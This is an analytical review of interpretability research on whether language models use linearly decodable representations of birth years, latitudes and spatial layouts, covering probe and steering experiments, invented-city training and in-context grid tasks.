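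A likely reason is that later tokens already contain the relevant information from the name by the middle of the network, so changing the name after that makes no difference. Probes still work well in the later layers, at least in Llama-2, where Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores levelled off after the halfway point. If the same is true of these models, the name's hidden state still contains a decodable year in the second half of the network, but the model no longer uses it.

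For latitude, the gap between the probe's direction and the random one narrowed. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that the direction "may not be significant for this attribute" and suggest that the model's nearly random answers could be the cause. That is sensible, because an intervention can't disturb a comparison the model isn't making. However, they write in their summary that their results hold across different numerical attributes and that models use linearly encoded information for numerical reasoning. The results support this for birth years in three models and death years in one, but not for latitude, which the researchers tested only in Llama 3 8B.

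The researchers also fitted a probe to predict "yes" or "no" from the hidden state of the question's last token. It was nearly perfect for births and deaths and less reliable for latitude. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the probe was predicting the model's own answer or the correct one. The model produces its answer from that same hidden state, so a probe should be able to predict the model's answer from it. If the probe predicted the correct answer even on questions the model got wrong, the result would be much more interesting, because the model would have worked out the comparison and then failed to output it.

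### What the flipped answers leave open

The measure counts any change of answer, including changes in the wrong direction. If the researchers shifted every second name towards later years, only "no" answers should change, to "yes". But the measure would equally count changes from a shift that pushed the model towards "no", or from one that made it answer "yes" regardless of the names. A flip rate well above half would be evidence against the explanation, because at most about half of the answers should change.

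Checking each change against a prediction can reveal failures that an overall success rate would hide. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shifting the positions of objects described in a prompt changed the answer as intended in 74.3% of cases overall, but in only 5% of cases when the target relation was "behind".

The random direction is also a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the few directions along which the hidden states of names actually differ. Partial least squares favours directions with a lot of variation, so a shift along its first component may disturb the model more than a random shift would, for reasons unrelated to birth years. A better control would be the first component for some other quantity, such as population. The result also depends on α, and El-Shangiti and colleagues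 list as a limitation that they did not explore how sensitive the effect is to it.

The choice of training examples for the probe matters more. Before fitting it, the researchers removed the comparisons that the model had answered incorrectly. This makes it easier to find a direction that the model uses when it succeeds, but the R² then describes only the successes. The comparisons a model gets right also probably include more pairs with a wide gap, which could raise the R². The researchers report no held-out names for the R², so it could be too high for that reason too.

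The removed questions are the ones that could explain the failures. If the decoded years of two people are in the wrong order whenever the model answers wrongly, its values are at fault, but if they are in the right order, the model had the information and did not use it. Heinzerling and Inui, two of the study's five authors, ended an earlier paper with almost exactly this question. They asked whether a model correctly says who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper, when the two are properly placed along a "birthyear" direction, and gets it wrong when they are not. The later study does not answer this because the researchers did no error analysis.

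### Changing the year a model states

The evidence is stronger on the earlier paper's question of whether a model's stated values depend on the directions a probe finds. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models for the birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes of well-known people and places. They fitted their probes to predict the value the model gave, whether or not it was true. They then shifted the hidden states of 100 held-out names in 80 steps from one extreme to the other and recorded the new answers. Each edit covered five layers and up to four tokens.

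The table shows four of the properties for Llama 2 13B. The last column is the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the value the model then output. It would be 1 if a larger edit always gave a larger value.

| Property | Probe R² | Rank correlation of edit and stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | at least 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | at least 0.79 | 0.55 |

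Elevation was the hardest property to decode, yet it responded to edits more consistently than birth year did. Longitude was easy to decode but responded poorly. The two columns measure different things, since R² penalises errors in the exact value and a rank correlation doesn't. Longitude is also at a disadvantage because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Still, the property with the highest probe score was not the one the model's answers followed most closely.

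Llama 2 13B correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As Heinzerling and Inui edited its activations further along the fifth of their directions, its answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Other directions gave less orderly results. When they edited the opposite way along the first direction, the model answered 1619 over a range of edit strengths, but stronger edits gave 1888 and then 1815. Along the second direction, edits towards earlier years had no effect. For the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, the edited model's answer went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may jump to numbers that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

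So the direction that a probe ranks first doesn't necessarily have the most regular effect on the output. El-Shangiti and colleagues intervened only on the first-ranked direction, and another might have worked better for latitude. Their latitude result is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use latitude at all, although the accuracy of 56.0% also suggests that it doesn't.

The edits also changed properties the researchers weren't targeting. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for other properties. In the 7B model, it was 0.65 and 0.53, so an edit affected other properties nearly as much as its target. Some of this is reasonable, because a person born later usually dies later. But the probe may also be partly finding a general direction for larger and smaller numbers, which the model turns into a year or a number of people depending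 on the question. Heinzerling and Inui suggest this explanation and note that it needs more work. If it is right, shifting Messi's "birth year" may also shift his height and salary, and a flipped answer would be weaker evidence that the model had compared years.

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened more locally, on single neurons. A neuron is one unit within a layer, which reads the hidden state through one set of weights and writes back to it through another. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such neuron in Llama-2-7b had activations that correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron's activation at a series of fixed values while the model predicted the next digit. Changing this one neuron's activation changed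 the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they repeated the intervention on nine other neurons in the same layer.

This experiment shows clearly that one neuron can influence a stated date, but it covers only three works. The researchers also held the neuron's activation fixed on every token, including the "19" just before the answer. The neuron may therefore have made certain digits more likely at the end of the sentence without changing what the model had recalled about the work.

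They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and found the Wikipedia passages where this worsened the model's predictions most. For one space neuron, all ten of the worst cases were about climate, which makes sense because climate depends heavily on latitude. In seven of them, the model had to predict a code from the Köppen system of climate types. For another, the word to predict was "Europe" in five of the ten worst cases. The link to time was less obvious for the time neuron from the first experiment. Only two of its ten worst cases required a digit of a year, and seven required part of a title, as after "third studio album".

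These lists show what the neurons contribute to, but not how much. Gurnee and Tegmark give only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron. They don't report an average over the whole text or compare the results with the effect of setting other neurons to zero. Neither experiment requires the model to relate one place or date to another.

A newer test tries to move the model's answer to a particular year instead of just "later" or "earlier". *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* steers the last token of a work's title along a fitted curve towards each year from 1950 to 2020, then measures the probability that the model gives a year within two years of the target. This is a much stricter criterion than whether the answer changed. Steering along the curve had some influence on the date the model gave, but the effect varied a good deal with the layer and the target year.

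### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and three co-authors tested whether the same kind of result holds for places. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, used two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted probes for the coordinates of cities, then used the probes to edit the hidden states:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t}$$

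$\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error, so each step changes the hidden state to bring the decoded position closer to the true one. Reversing the step's sign moves it farther away.

In the main experiment, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence stating which country a city is in. The researchers edited the activation of the last token of the city's name at layer 12, in 80 steps. Moving the decoded positions closer to the truth raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. Moving them away cut accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. The researchers conclude that the model uses the spatial information, and they suggest that the gain was so small because the model was already close to its best performance.

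That explanation is hard to accept. A 50-point drop to almost zero means the model began with only about half of the countries right, so it had plenty of room to improve. If wrong positions had caused the errors, correcting the positions should have fixed many of those errors. Either the errors had another cause, or the model's answer doesn't depend much on the coordinates the probe reads.

The large loss is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two edits differed in size. If the probe's error is a squared distance, one of the two measures that Chen and colleagues used, then each step is proportional to the remaining error. Steps towards the truth therefore shrink as the error falls, while steps away from it keep growing. The edits towards the truth raised the model's score for the right country by 0.0118 on average, while the edits away lowered it by 9.25, nearly 800 times as much.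 The edits away may have moved the hidden states far outside the range that the later layers can handle. In a related experiment, random changes had no effect, but the researchers don't report whether those changes were as large.

That related experiment used a separate classifier, trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The researchers edited Tokyo's hidden state until the probe placed it closer to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but its top answer did not change. This shift fits a map-like representation, but a model that held only a yes-or-no feature for each country could produce the same shift, because pushing a city towards Buenos Aires would strengthen the South American features.

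Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises two objections to this study from the philosophy of mind. He accepts that a structure inside a model can resemble a real map, but argues that the resemblance matters only if the model uses it. For that, later processing has to be sensitive to the structure, and the model's success has to depend on how well the structure matches the world.

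His first objection is that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the wrong standard. DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so a successful answer for them is the most probable one, even when it is false. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people kept writing that it was Warsaw, "Warsaw" would still be a good prediction. The objection is right in principle, but it probably makes little difference here, because when people write a city's name followed by a country, the country is nearly always the correct one.

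The second, more serious objection is that Chen and colleagues changed how well the hidden states matched the real map but never tested a rival structure, such as which place names tend to occur near each other in text. Text about Australia may mention Sydney more often than Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital, so word patterns and facts sometimes disagree. Williams proposes separately changing how well the hidden states match each structure and comparing the effects on performance. Co-occurrence is a strong rival because Barenholtz's probes came fairly close to the language model's scores using word vectors built only from co-occurrence.

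Williams's distinction also applies to comparisons of people. El-Shangiti and colleagues showed that the models' answers are sensitive to the probe's direction. To show that the models succeed because of that direction, they would have to move each person's decoded year closer to the true one and find that accuracy rose above 75.6%. If accuracy stayed the same, as it nearly did for GPT-Neo's countries, the model would need something other than more accurate values.

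### What else could decide the answer?

A model that compares two people can rely on clues other than the values decoded from it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), researchers asked models to compare entities on a numerical property and also extracted the numbers that the models associated with each one. The models often did not use their own numbers. The study tested three shortcuts: picking the more popular entity, the one that comes first in the prompt, or the one whose name is closer in meaning to words for "large".

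These clues often agree with the facts and with one another. The longer of two rivers, for example, may also be more famous and appear in more sentences about long rivers. A model that relied on fame would then seem to know the lengths. To separate the clues, the researchers labelled each pair by whether each shortcut, and the model's own numbers, gave the right answer. They could then examine pairs where the clues disagreed.

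The spelling of names may explain much of the accuracy on birth and death years. Garg's predictor, which saw only fragments of names, reached an R² of 0.60 on the year of death of historical figures. By the formula for random pairs, that would put about 78% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than the 74.8% that Llama 3 8B achieved on death years. The two sets of people are different, and names probably reveal less about people from the last two centuries than about people spread over 3,000 years. But a model could score around 75% from a rough sense of which name sounds older, without subtracting one recalled year from another.

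This is not true of latitude. A method that used only the spelling of place names predicted the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.61, which would order about 79% of random pairs correctly. Llama 3 8B ordered 56.0% correctly.

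## Can a model reason with a map it has learned from descriptions?

A model that correctly puts Milan farther north than Toronto may have read that fact somewhere. Researchers can rule this out by inventing the places, because they then control all the spatial information the model receives about them, whether they train it on descriptions of an imaginary city or put a layout in the prompt.

With enough training sentences, a small model can work out distances that none of those sentences state. But a layout that a probe can find in the hidden states often helps little when the task changes.

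### An invented city

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a square city 100 km across, with 1,024 places at random positions and a grid of roads one kilometre apart. Each place has a code, such as p114, instead of a name. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on two kinds of text about the city. One gives the distance and compass direction from one place to another. The other gives the best route between two places, such as going north on one road for 2 km and then east on another for 10 km. Neither contains coordinates.

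The 1,024 places form 1,047,552 pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. The researchers trained the model on sentences describing 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They kept A to B and B to A together in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not answer a test question by reversing a sentence it had seen. Its distances were off by 0.11% on average and its directions by 0.79%. When it was trained on 40% of the pairs, the errors rose to 2.63% and 5.36%.

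The test used new pairs of places the model had already seen in training. Each place appeared in training with about 800 others, and a single distance and direction from a known place is enough to fix a position. Ordinary text gives much less of this information. Still, no training sentence contained the answers, so the model must have combined information from different sentences. It did almost as well on 1,000 real places with their names removed, with errors of 0.30% and 0.53%.

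### Why a linear probe missed the distances

The researchers then fitted probes to the last hidden state of each place's code. They compared a linear probe with a nonlinear one that had two layers of 128 and 64 units. To decode the distance and direction between two places, they joined the two hidden states end to end as the probe's input.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
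|---|---|---|
| Position of one place, average error | 4.99 km | 1.18 km |
| Distance between two places, average error | 17.89 km | 0.85 km |
| Distance between two places, R² | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Direction between two places, average error | 52° | 3.5° |

Both probes located single places well. Before the training, the nonlinear probe's average error was 39 km. The linear probe's error of 4.99 km may understate how linear the map is, because the probe learned from only about 920 places, each represented by a hidden state of 896 numbers, and had no penalty on large weights.

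The linear probe did badly on distance because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. Given the joined hidden states of two places, a linear probe can only score each place and add the two scores. The most useful score is a place's average distance from a random point in the city, which is 77 km for a corner and 38 km for the centre. For places spread evenly over a square, the best sum of two such scores predicts distance with an R² of about 0.23.

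An R² of 0.20 is therefore close to the most a linear probe could achieve here, even if the model held a perfect map. Xia and colleagues suspected that joining the two hidden states might be part of the reason for the low R². A fairer test would decode each position with the linear probe and then apply the distance formula. With the errors in the table, this would give an R² of about 0.94.

The model's own answers were more precise than either probe's estimates. Two random points in the city are about 52 km apart on average, so an error of 0.11% is roughly 60 metres, compared with 850 metres for the nonlinear probe. The model must have used something more exact than the probe could recover.

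### Better answers from a worse map

The results so far come from a model that Xia and colleagues trained to predict every token in the text. They trained a second copy on questions and answers alone and scored it only on the answers, so it never had to predict the code of a place.

| | Trained on all the text | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Error in unseen distances | 0.11% | 0.003% |
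| Error in unseen directions | 0.79% | 0.025% |
| Average error of decoded positions | 1.18 km | 23.10 km |
| R² of decoded positions | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| Match between distances and angles in the hidden states and on the map (correlation) | 0.82 to 0.91 | at most 0.07 |

The copy trained on answers gave much more accurate distances and directions, but its positions were much harder to decode. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need an orderly arrangement of places in its hidden states to predict how they relate. Earlier sections described the opposite case, where the values were decodable but the answers were poor.

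However, they report probes only for the last hidden state. The copy trained on answers may keep usable positions in an earlier layer, where later tokens can attend to them.

### Putting the map to another use

The model had been trained to predict distances. To test whether its map was useful for anything else, Xia and colleagues gave it some extra training on yes-or-no questions about areas, such as whether one place lies within a given radius of another. They left a quarter of the places out of these questions. For the places left out, the model then correctly answered 97.1% of questions about circles and 97.9% of questions about triangles. So it could apply what it knew about those places to a new kind of question after practising that kind of question on other places.

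Routes were harder. The route training left out 200 places entirely, and the model that had already learned distances and directions got none of the routes between them exactly right. Its map still transferred roughly. Its routes ended about 10 km from the destination on average and headed in nearly the right direction, while a model without that earlier training missed by about 50 km. When the training also included routes linking the 200 places to the others, the model got 83.6% of the routes among the 200 exactly right.

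Xia and colleagues also tested how the model handles a detour. They took 10,000 routes it had got right, changed one important step in each, and let it continue. When the change put the model on a different road, the next road it chose was possible from its new position in only 11.9% of cases, and it ended 27 km from the destination on average. It recovered better at junctions where many training routes turned. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that its knowledge of the road network is fragmented.

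Imprecision may explain some of the failures. On undisturbed routes, a nonlinear probe could decode the model's current position to within 3 km in a city 100 km across. There is a road every kilometre, so an error of 3 km leaves several roads to choose from. The researchers did not intervene on the decoded positions, and they acknowledge that they have not fully analysed how the model uses its map when it answers.

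### Layouts learned from the prompt

A model can also pick up a layout from a single prompt, with no further training. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated everyday words to the squares of a 4×4 or 5×5 grid. They then wrote out a random walk, a long list in which each word is a neighbour on the grid of the one before. For words placed along a line of 16 or 25 positions, they listed neighbouring pairs instead. The prompt never showed the layout.

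They ran this on three sizes of Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and on OLMo 2 13B. As the walk gets longer, the hidden states of neighbouring words generally become more alike. One of their measures of this is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j} \|h_i - h_j\|^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. *E* falls as neighbours become more alike compared with other pairs. The other measure is the correlation between the distance separating two hidden states and the number of steps between the two words on the grid.

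After the walk, the prompt gave about ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Because the words were arbitrary, it could only apply the rule by using the layout.

The open models did poorly, with best results of about 40%, on the 4×4 grid. When the rule was to move one square down, this is hardly better than the 33% a model could score by naming a random neighbour from the walk. When the rule was to move two squares down, naming a neighbour would not work, and guessing among the 16 words would score about 6%. The models therefore made some use of the layout on the smallest grid.

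Accuracy was much higher when Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, with some models scoring above 75% on the 4×4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Longer walks did not help, and neither did showing the model solved examples of the whole task beforehand. One clue to the difficulty is that the words' hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully when the words reappeared in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk.

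In another experiment, models had to continue the walk with any valid neighbour, and only the position of the walk changed. They usually succeeded when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that the next word followed directly, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply. The grid was just as visible in the hidden states in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that they can be decoded but play no causal role in the answer. The evidence fits this, but it is indirect because the researchers did not alter any hidden states. The similarity between neighbours may also arise without a map. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so if each word's hidden state carries over some information from the word before it, neighbouring words will have similar hidden states. The hidden states could then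 resemble a grid even if the model doesn't keep track of rows and columns, and there would be no map to apply the rule to.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Some did much better than the open models on lines when the rules had one or two steps, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

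Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt spelled out the grid, so they could learn the rule. The researchers could not inspect the models' hidden states, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind the walk. Most descriptions mentioned a grid of the right size, but the test was lenient, because a description counted even if it put the words in the wrong squares. The models scored higher on the original task when they were told the size of the grid and that the rule links one position to another, but they still made mistakes.

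Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised Flash's scores substantially. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's hidden states may sometimes hold a usable layout, and that faulty written reasoning keeps the model from using it. If so, the explanation for the open models doesn't apply to every model.

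### Positions that fade before the answer

Some prompts state the layout openly, so the model only has to keep track of it. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, the researchers gave two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and one of Llama 3 8B three kinds of task:

- combining statements such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A" to work out where one object lies relative to another;
- following turns to work out which way a person ends up facing;
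- following movements, reflections and rotations to work out a final position in three dimensions.

Each question had four options, and the model answered with a single letter. The table shows the English results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows the best score that a linear probe for the relevant position or direction reached at any layer.

| Task | Accuracy (guessing: 25%) | Best probe R² |
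|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 49% | 0.37 (layer 19) |
| Facing direction | 28% | about 0 |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 (layer 20) |

The researchers interpret the sharp drop in probe scores in the final layers as a failure to keep spatial information for the final decision, but this may be too pessimistic. By the last layers, the hidden state has to encode a letter from A to D, and the position is no longer needed if the model has already selected an answer. The drop would be a sign of failure if it came earlier or were larger on questions the model gets wrong, but the researchers don't compare these with the questions it gets right.

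Their interventions fit either reading. They replaced hidden states with ones from a version of the question in which one movement was different. The answers shifted towards the altered position, most strongly when they replaced states in layers 14 to 18. Replacing states in the final layers had almost no effect. By then, the model either no longer represented the position or had already used it.

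The researchers also broke the hidden states down into simpler components, called features, and looked for the ones that mattered in each task. Only 12% to 18% of these features overlapped between tasks, and the overlap should be larger if the model used one map for all kinds of spatial questions. Removing the most important features cut accuracy by 14.5% on final positions and by 29% on facing direction. The 29% drop means little because the model was barely better than guessing at that task before the features were removed.

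Several details make the study's evidence weaker than its conclusions suggest. The probe scores for Llama 3 8B are about the same as for Qwen, at 0.38 and 0.39, but Llama's accuracy was between 2% and 4%, far below guessing. Llama probably failed to give its answers as letters, in which case its accuracy doesn't measure its spatial ability. The results list layer 31 as the best layer for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers. The peak score for final positions is about 0.25 in the text but about 0.40 in the results. In the published example of that task, one of the options is correct only if reflecting a position "across the z-axis" reverses the z-coordinate, whereas in standard geometry it reverses the other two.

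### Moving an object or choosing a word?

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* uses even simpler prompts, such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the relation in these prompts with almost perfect accuracy. But the relation is a word in the prompt, so the probes only had to detect which word was there.

The researchers also tested whether relations add up, so that the direction for "above" plus the direction for "right" gives the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". When they reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions that separate the relations, the sum matched the real direction almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction). In the full hidden states, the average was 0.40. Most of what distinguishes a diagonal relation lies outside the few dimensions that the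 researchers selected.

For the intervention, they asked the model where the object was and, just before it answered, added the direction for one relation to the hidden state of the last token. They counted the answer as a success if it contained that relation, and ran 100 trials for each relation.

| Intended relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
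| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

These make up the overall rate of 74.3% given earlier. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens. This can't explain the worst result, which was for "behind", a single word.

They take the successes as evidence that the model uses its spatial representation to answer. But the same successes would follow if the added direction simply made "above" more likely as the next word. A question with a different answer could distinguish these explanations. If the intervention had moved the cup above the table in the model's representation, the model should also say that the table is below the cup. The city experiments tested for this kind of transfer, but this study did not.

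### Giving the model a location directly

One possible remedy is to give a model an orderly representation of location rather than rely on it to form one. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to describe a place from its coordinates, using Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, and compared several ways of giving the models the location.

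Coordinates written as text reach the model as a string of digits, in which neighbouring places can differ in several tokens while distant ones can share many. The alternative is to convert the coordinates into a list of 144 numbers that varies smoothly across the map. A learned matrix turns this list into the same kind of input the model gets for an ordinary token, so the location enters the model as one extra token.

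Chu and colleagues tested the models at locations from the training data and in areas they had kept out of it. The scores below measure how closely a model's description matches the real one, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model and city | Known locations, text | Known locations, continuous | New areas, text | New areas, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, Los Angeles | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 |
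| gpt-oss-20b, London | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Los Angeles | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, London | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Los Angeles | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 4 12B, London | 0.583 | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

Text coordinates were usually better at known locations, and continuous ones were better in new areas for every model and city. The gains in new areas were small, between 0.002 and 0.020. For comparison, reusing the descriptions of the four nearest known listings scored 0.521 in Los Angeles and 0.531 in London. With continuous coordinates, Gemma 4 in London lost more at known locations than it gained in new areas.

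To check whether the generated descriptions contained useful geography, the researchers added them to the training data of a separate model that finds the location a description refers to. For London, this model put the true location within the top 1% of the map's area 55.1% of the time without the added descriptions, 56.0% with descriptions from Gemma 4 and continuous locations, and 55.6% with descriptions from Gemma 4 and text coordinates.

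The change to the hidden states was easier to see. Nonlinear probes recovered coordinates from the models with continuous locations about as well as from those with text coordinates, and often better in the middle and later layers. When Chu and colleagues grouped similar hidden states and coloured them on a map, they found connected regions for continuous locations and scattered patches for text coordinates. They see this as evidence that the models organise what they know as a continuous map.

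Some of that order comes from the input. Nearby places receive similar lists of numbers, so their hidden states would tend to be similar even if the model did nothing useful with the numbers. The researchers did not intervene on the hidden states to test whether the new order caused the better descriptions.

They also didn't ask the models for a distance or a direction, so it remains unknown whether a smoother map would make them better at either. And the method needs coordinates as input, so a model given only the names Milan and Toronto would still have to recall where they are.

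## Why can a recalled date fail to reach the answer unless it is written out?

A language model may be able to give two people's birth dates and still give the wrong answer when asked which of them is older. To answer in one word, the model must recall both dates, bring them together and compare them in a single pass through its layers. Experiments on invented people and on GPT-4 suggest that models often fail at the later steps even when they can recall both dates. Writing the dates down first usually helps a great deal, because the model no longer has to do all the steps in one pass.

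### Everything in one pass

A model runs the text through its layers once for each token it produces. In each pass, information can move up a layer, or from earlier tokens to later ones through attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens. It can't move down a layer or back to an earlier token.

Take the question "Was Cristiano Ronaldo born before Lionel Messi?" The lower layers have to combine the tokens of each name and retrieve that person's birth year. This leaves one year in the hidden state at the end of "Ronaldo" and another at the end of "Messi". But the model gives its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so attention has to copy both years there, and a higher layer has to compare them. (The comparison could also happen at "Messi", which can read from "Ronaldo", and attention would then copy only the result.) In a model with *L* layers,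 the steps have to finish in this order:

$$\ell_{\text{recall}} < \ell_{\text{carry}} < \ell_{\text{compare}} \le L$$

Each ℓ is the layer at which that step is complete.

A probe at the name tests only whether the date can be decoded there. The researcher can pick the layer where the probe scores best, but the model runs its layers in a fixed order. If a birth year becomes clear only in layer 25 and the layers that compare numbers come earlier, the probe succeeds and the model fails. The model also fails if the year forms early enough but attention never copies it to the last token. When El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted a name's decoded birth year, the shift stopped affecting the answer about halfway through the network, so a year that formed at the name after that point would have come too late.

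Once a model has written "1985", the year enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so all the layers are available for the comparison.

### A population of invented people

To tell recall apart from the steps that follow it, researchers need a model whose knowledge they control. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on 2 October 1996 and studied communications. They trained a small model from scratch on only these biographies, using five versions of each with different wording and sentence order. Models trained on only one version per person answered 9.7% of simple factual questions correctly, compared with more than 96.6% for models trained on five.

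The model was then trained on questions about up to 50,000 of the people and tested on the other 50,000. It had read the test people's biographies but had never seen a question about them. It could give their birth dates almost perfectly and their subjects 98% of the time.

The new questions required one more step: the model had to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, or whether one person's birth month came later in the year than another's. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject, and by how much. They trained one copy of the model only to answer directly. For a second copy, half of the training examples gave the facts before the answer, as in "October; September. No." They tested the second copy both with and without stating the facts first.

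| Question | People in training | Guessing | Trained and tested on direct answers | Trained on both, facts written first | Trained on both, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% | 80.3% |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Later birth month? | 10,000 | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| Later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% | 86.7% |
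| Luckier subject? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% | 55.0% |
| Difference in luckiness | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

(Guessing can score above 50% because two people may share a month or a subject, and "no" is then the right answer.)

There are only twelve months to sort into odd and even, so a few dozen examples should be enough to learn the rule. Yet after training on 10,000 people, the model was still wrong about a quarter of the time when it answered directly. When it wrote the month first, it wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time, and its final answer was right 94.2% of the time. Judging every correct month correctly and guessing on the others would give 95.5%, so most of its remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month.

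The same arithmetic works for comparing two months. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 82.7% of the time, so it would have both months right for about 68% of pairs. Correct guesses on the rest bring the expected accuracy to about 86%, close to the 87.7% it achieved. The model had therefore learned to compare months almost perfectly once they were written out, but it scored only 67.0% when it didn't write them.

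Two obvious remedies did little. Training the model to state single facts before it saw any harder questions raised direct accuracy on even months only from 75.9% to 76.4% (after 10,000 people) and on later months from 85.6% to 88.6% (after 50,000). Training on examples with the facts written out also didn't teach it to answer without writing them out, as the last column of the table shows.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently manipulate the knowledge they have stored, though the models did learn some of these tasks. Direct answers about even months reached 95.3% accuracy after training on 50,000 people. In a larger experiment with 5 million people and a bigger model, direct answers about the luckier subject reached 69.7% after training on 2.5 million people. The paper calls this barely better than guessing, which understates the result, but the model scored 94.4%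 when it wrote the subjects first. The exact difference in luckiness was much harder, with direct answers right 1.2% of the time, against 78.9% with the subjects written out.

These models were also pretrained only on biographies, so they had to learn the order of the months from the training questions. A model trained on ordinary text has already learned that order and may also represent years along a line, which could make direct comparison easier. But the model that wrote out the facts first had the same limited pretraining, and it learned the order quickly.

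### Getting to the year

The biographies gave birth dates in American order, such as "October 2, 1996", and a model that could recite the full date sometimes failed when asked for the year alone. It had learned to produce the year after the month and day, but the question required it to give the year without them.

Order also mattered for employers. In one set of biographies, the employer always came before the employer's city. Models trained on these biographies could name the employer and then the city almost perfectly, but did much worse when they had to name the city first, even though the employer determines the city.

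Comparing birth years requires a similar step, since the model must get from each name to a year without writing anything in between. Real text should make this easier, because it gives birth years in many forms, including on their own. Even so, a model that can recite a full birth date may not be able to use the year in a direct answer.

### GPT-4 and people born close together

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 could give 99% of their birth dates. They then asked it whether one person was born earlier than another, allowing only a yes or no answer, for 1,000 random pairs from each of several periods. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, where guessing would score 51.0%, and 52.3% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would score 54.5%.

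The researchers suggest that the drop reflects how much of GPT-4's training text was about the people in each group. But the drop could also occur without any difference in training data, because people born within the same decade are harder to put in order. Suppose births are spread evenly over each period and GPT-4 compares two years that are each off by a random amount. A typical error of about 19 years would give a score of 71% for 1900–1950. The same error would give about 55% for 1900–1910, which is within the margin of error of the actual score.

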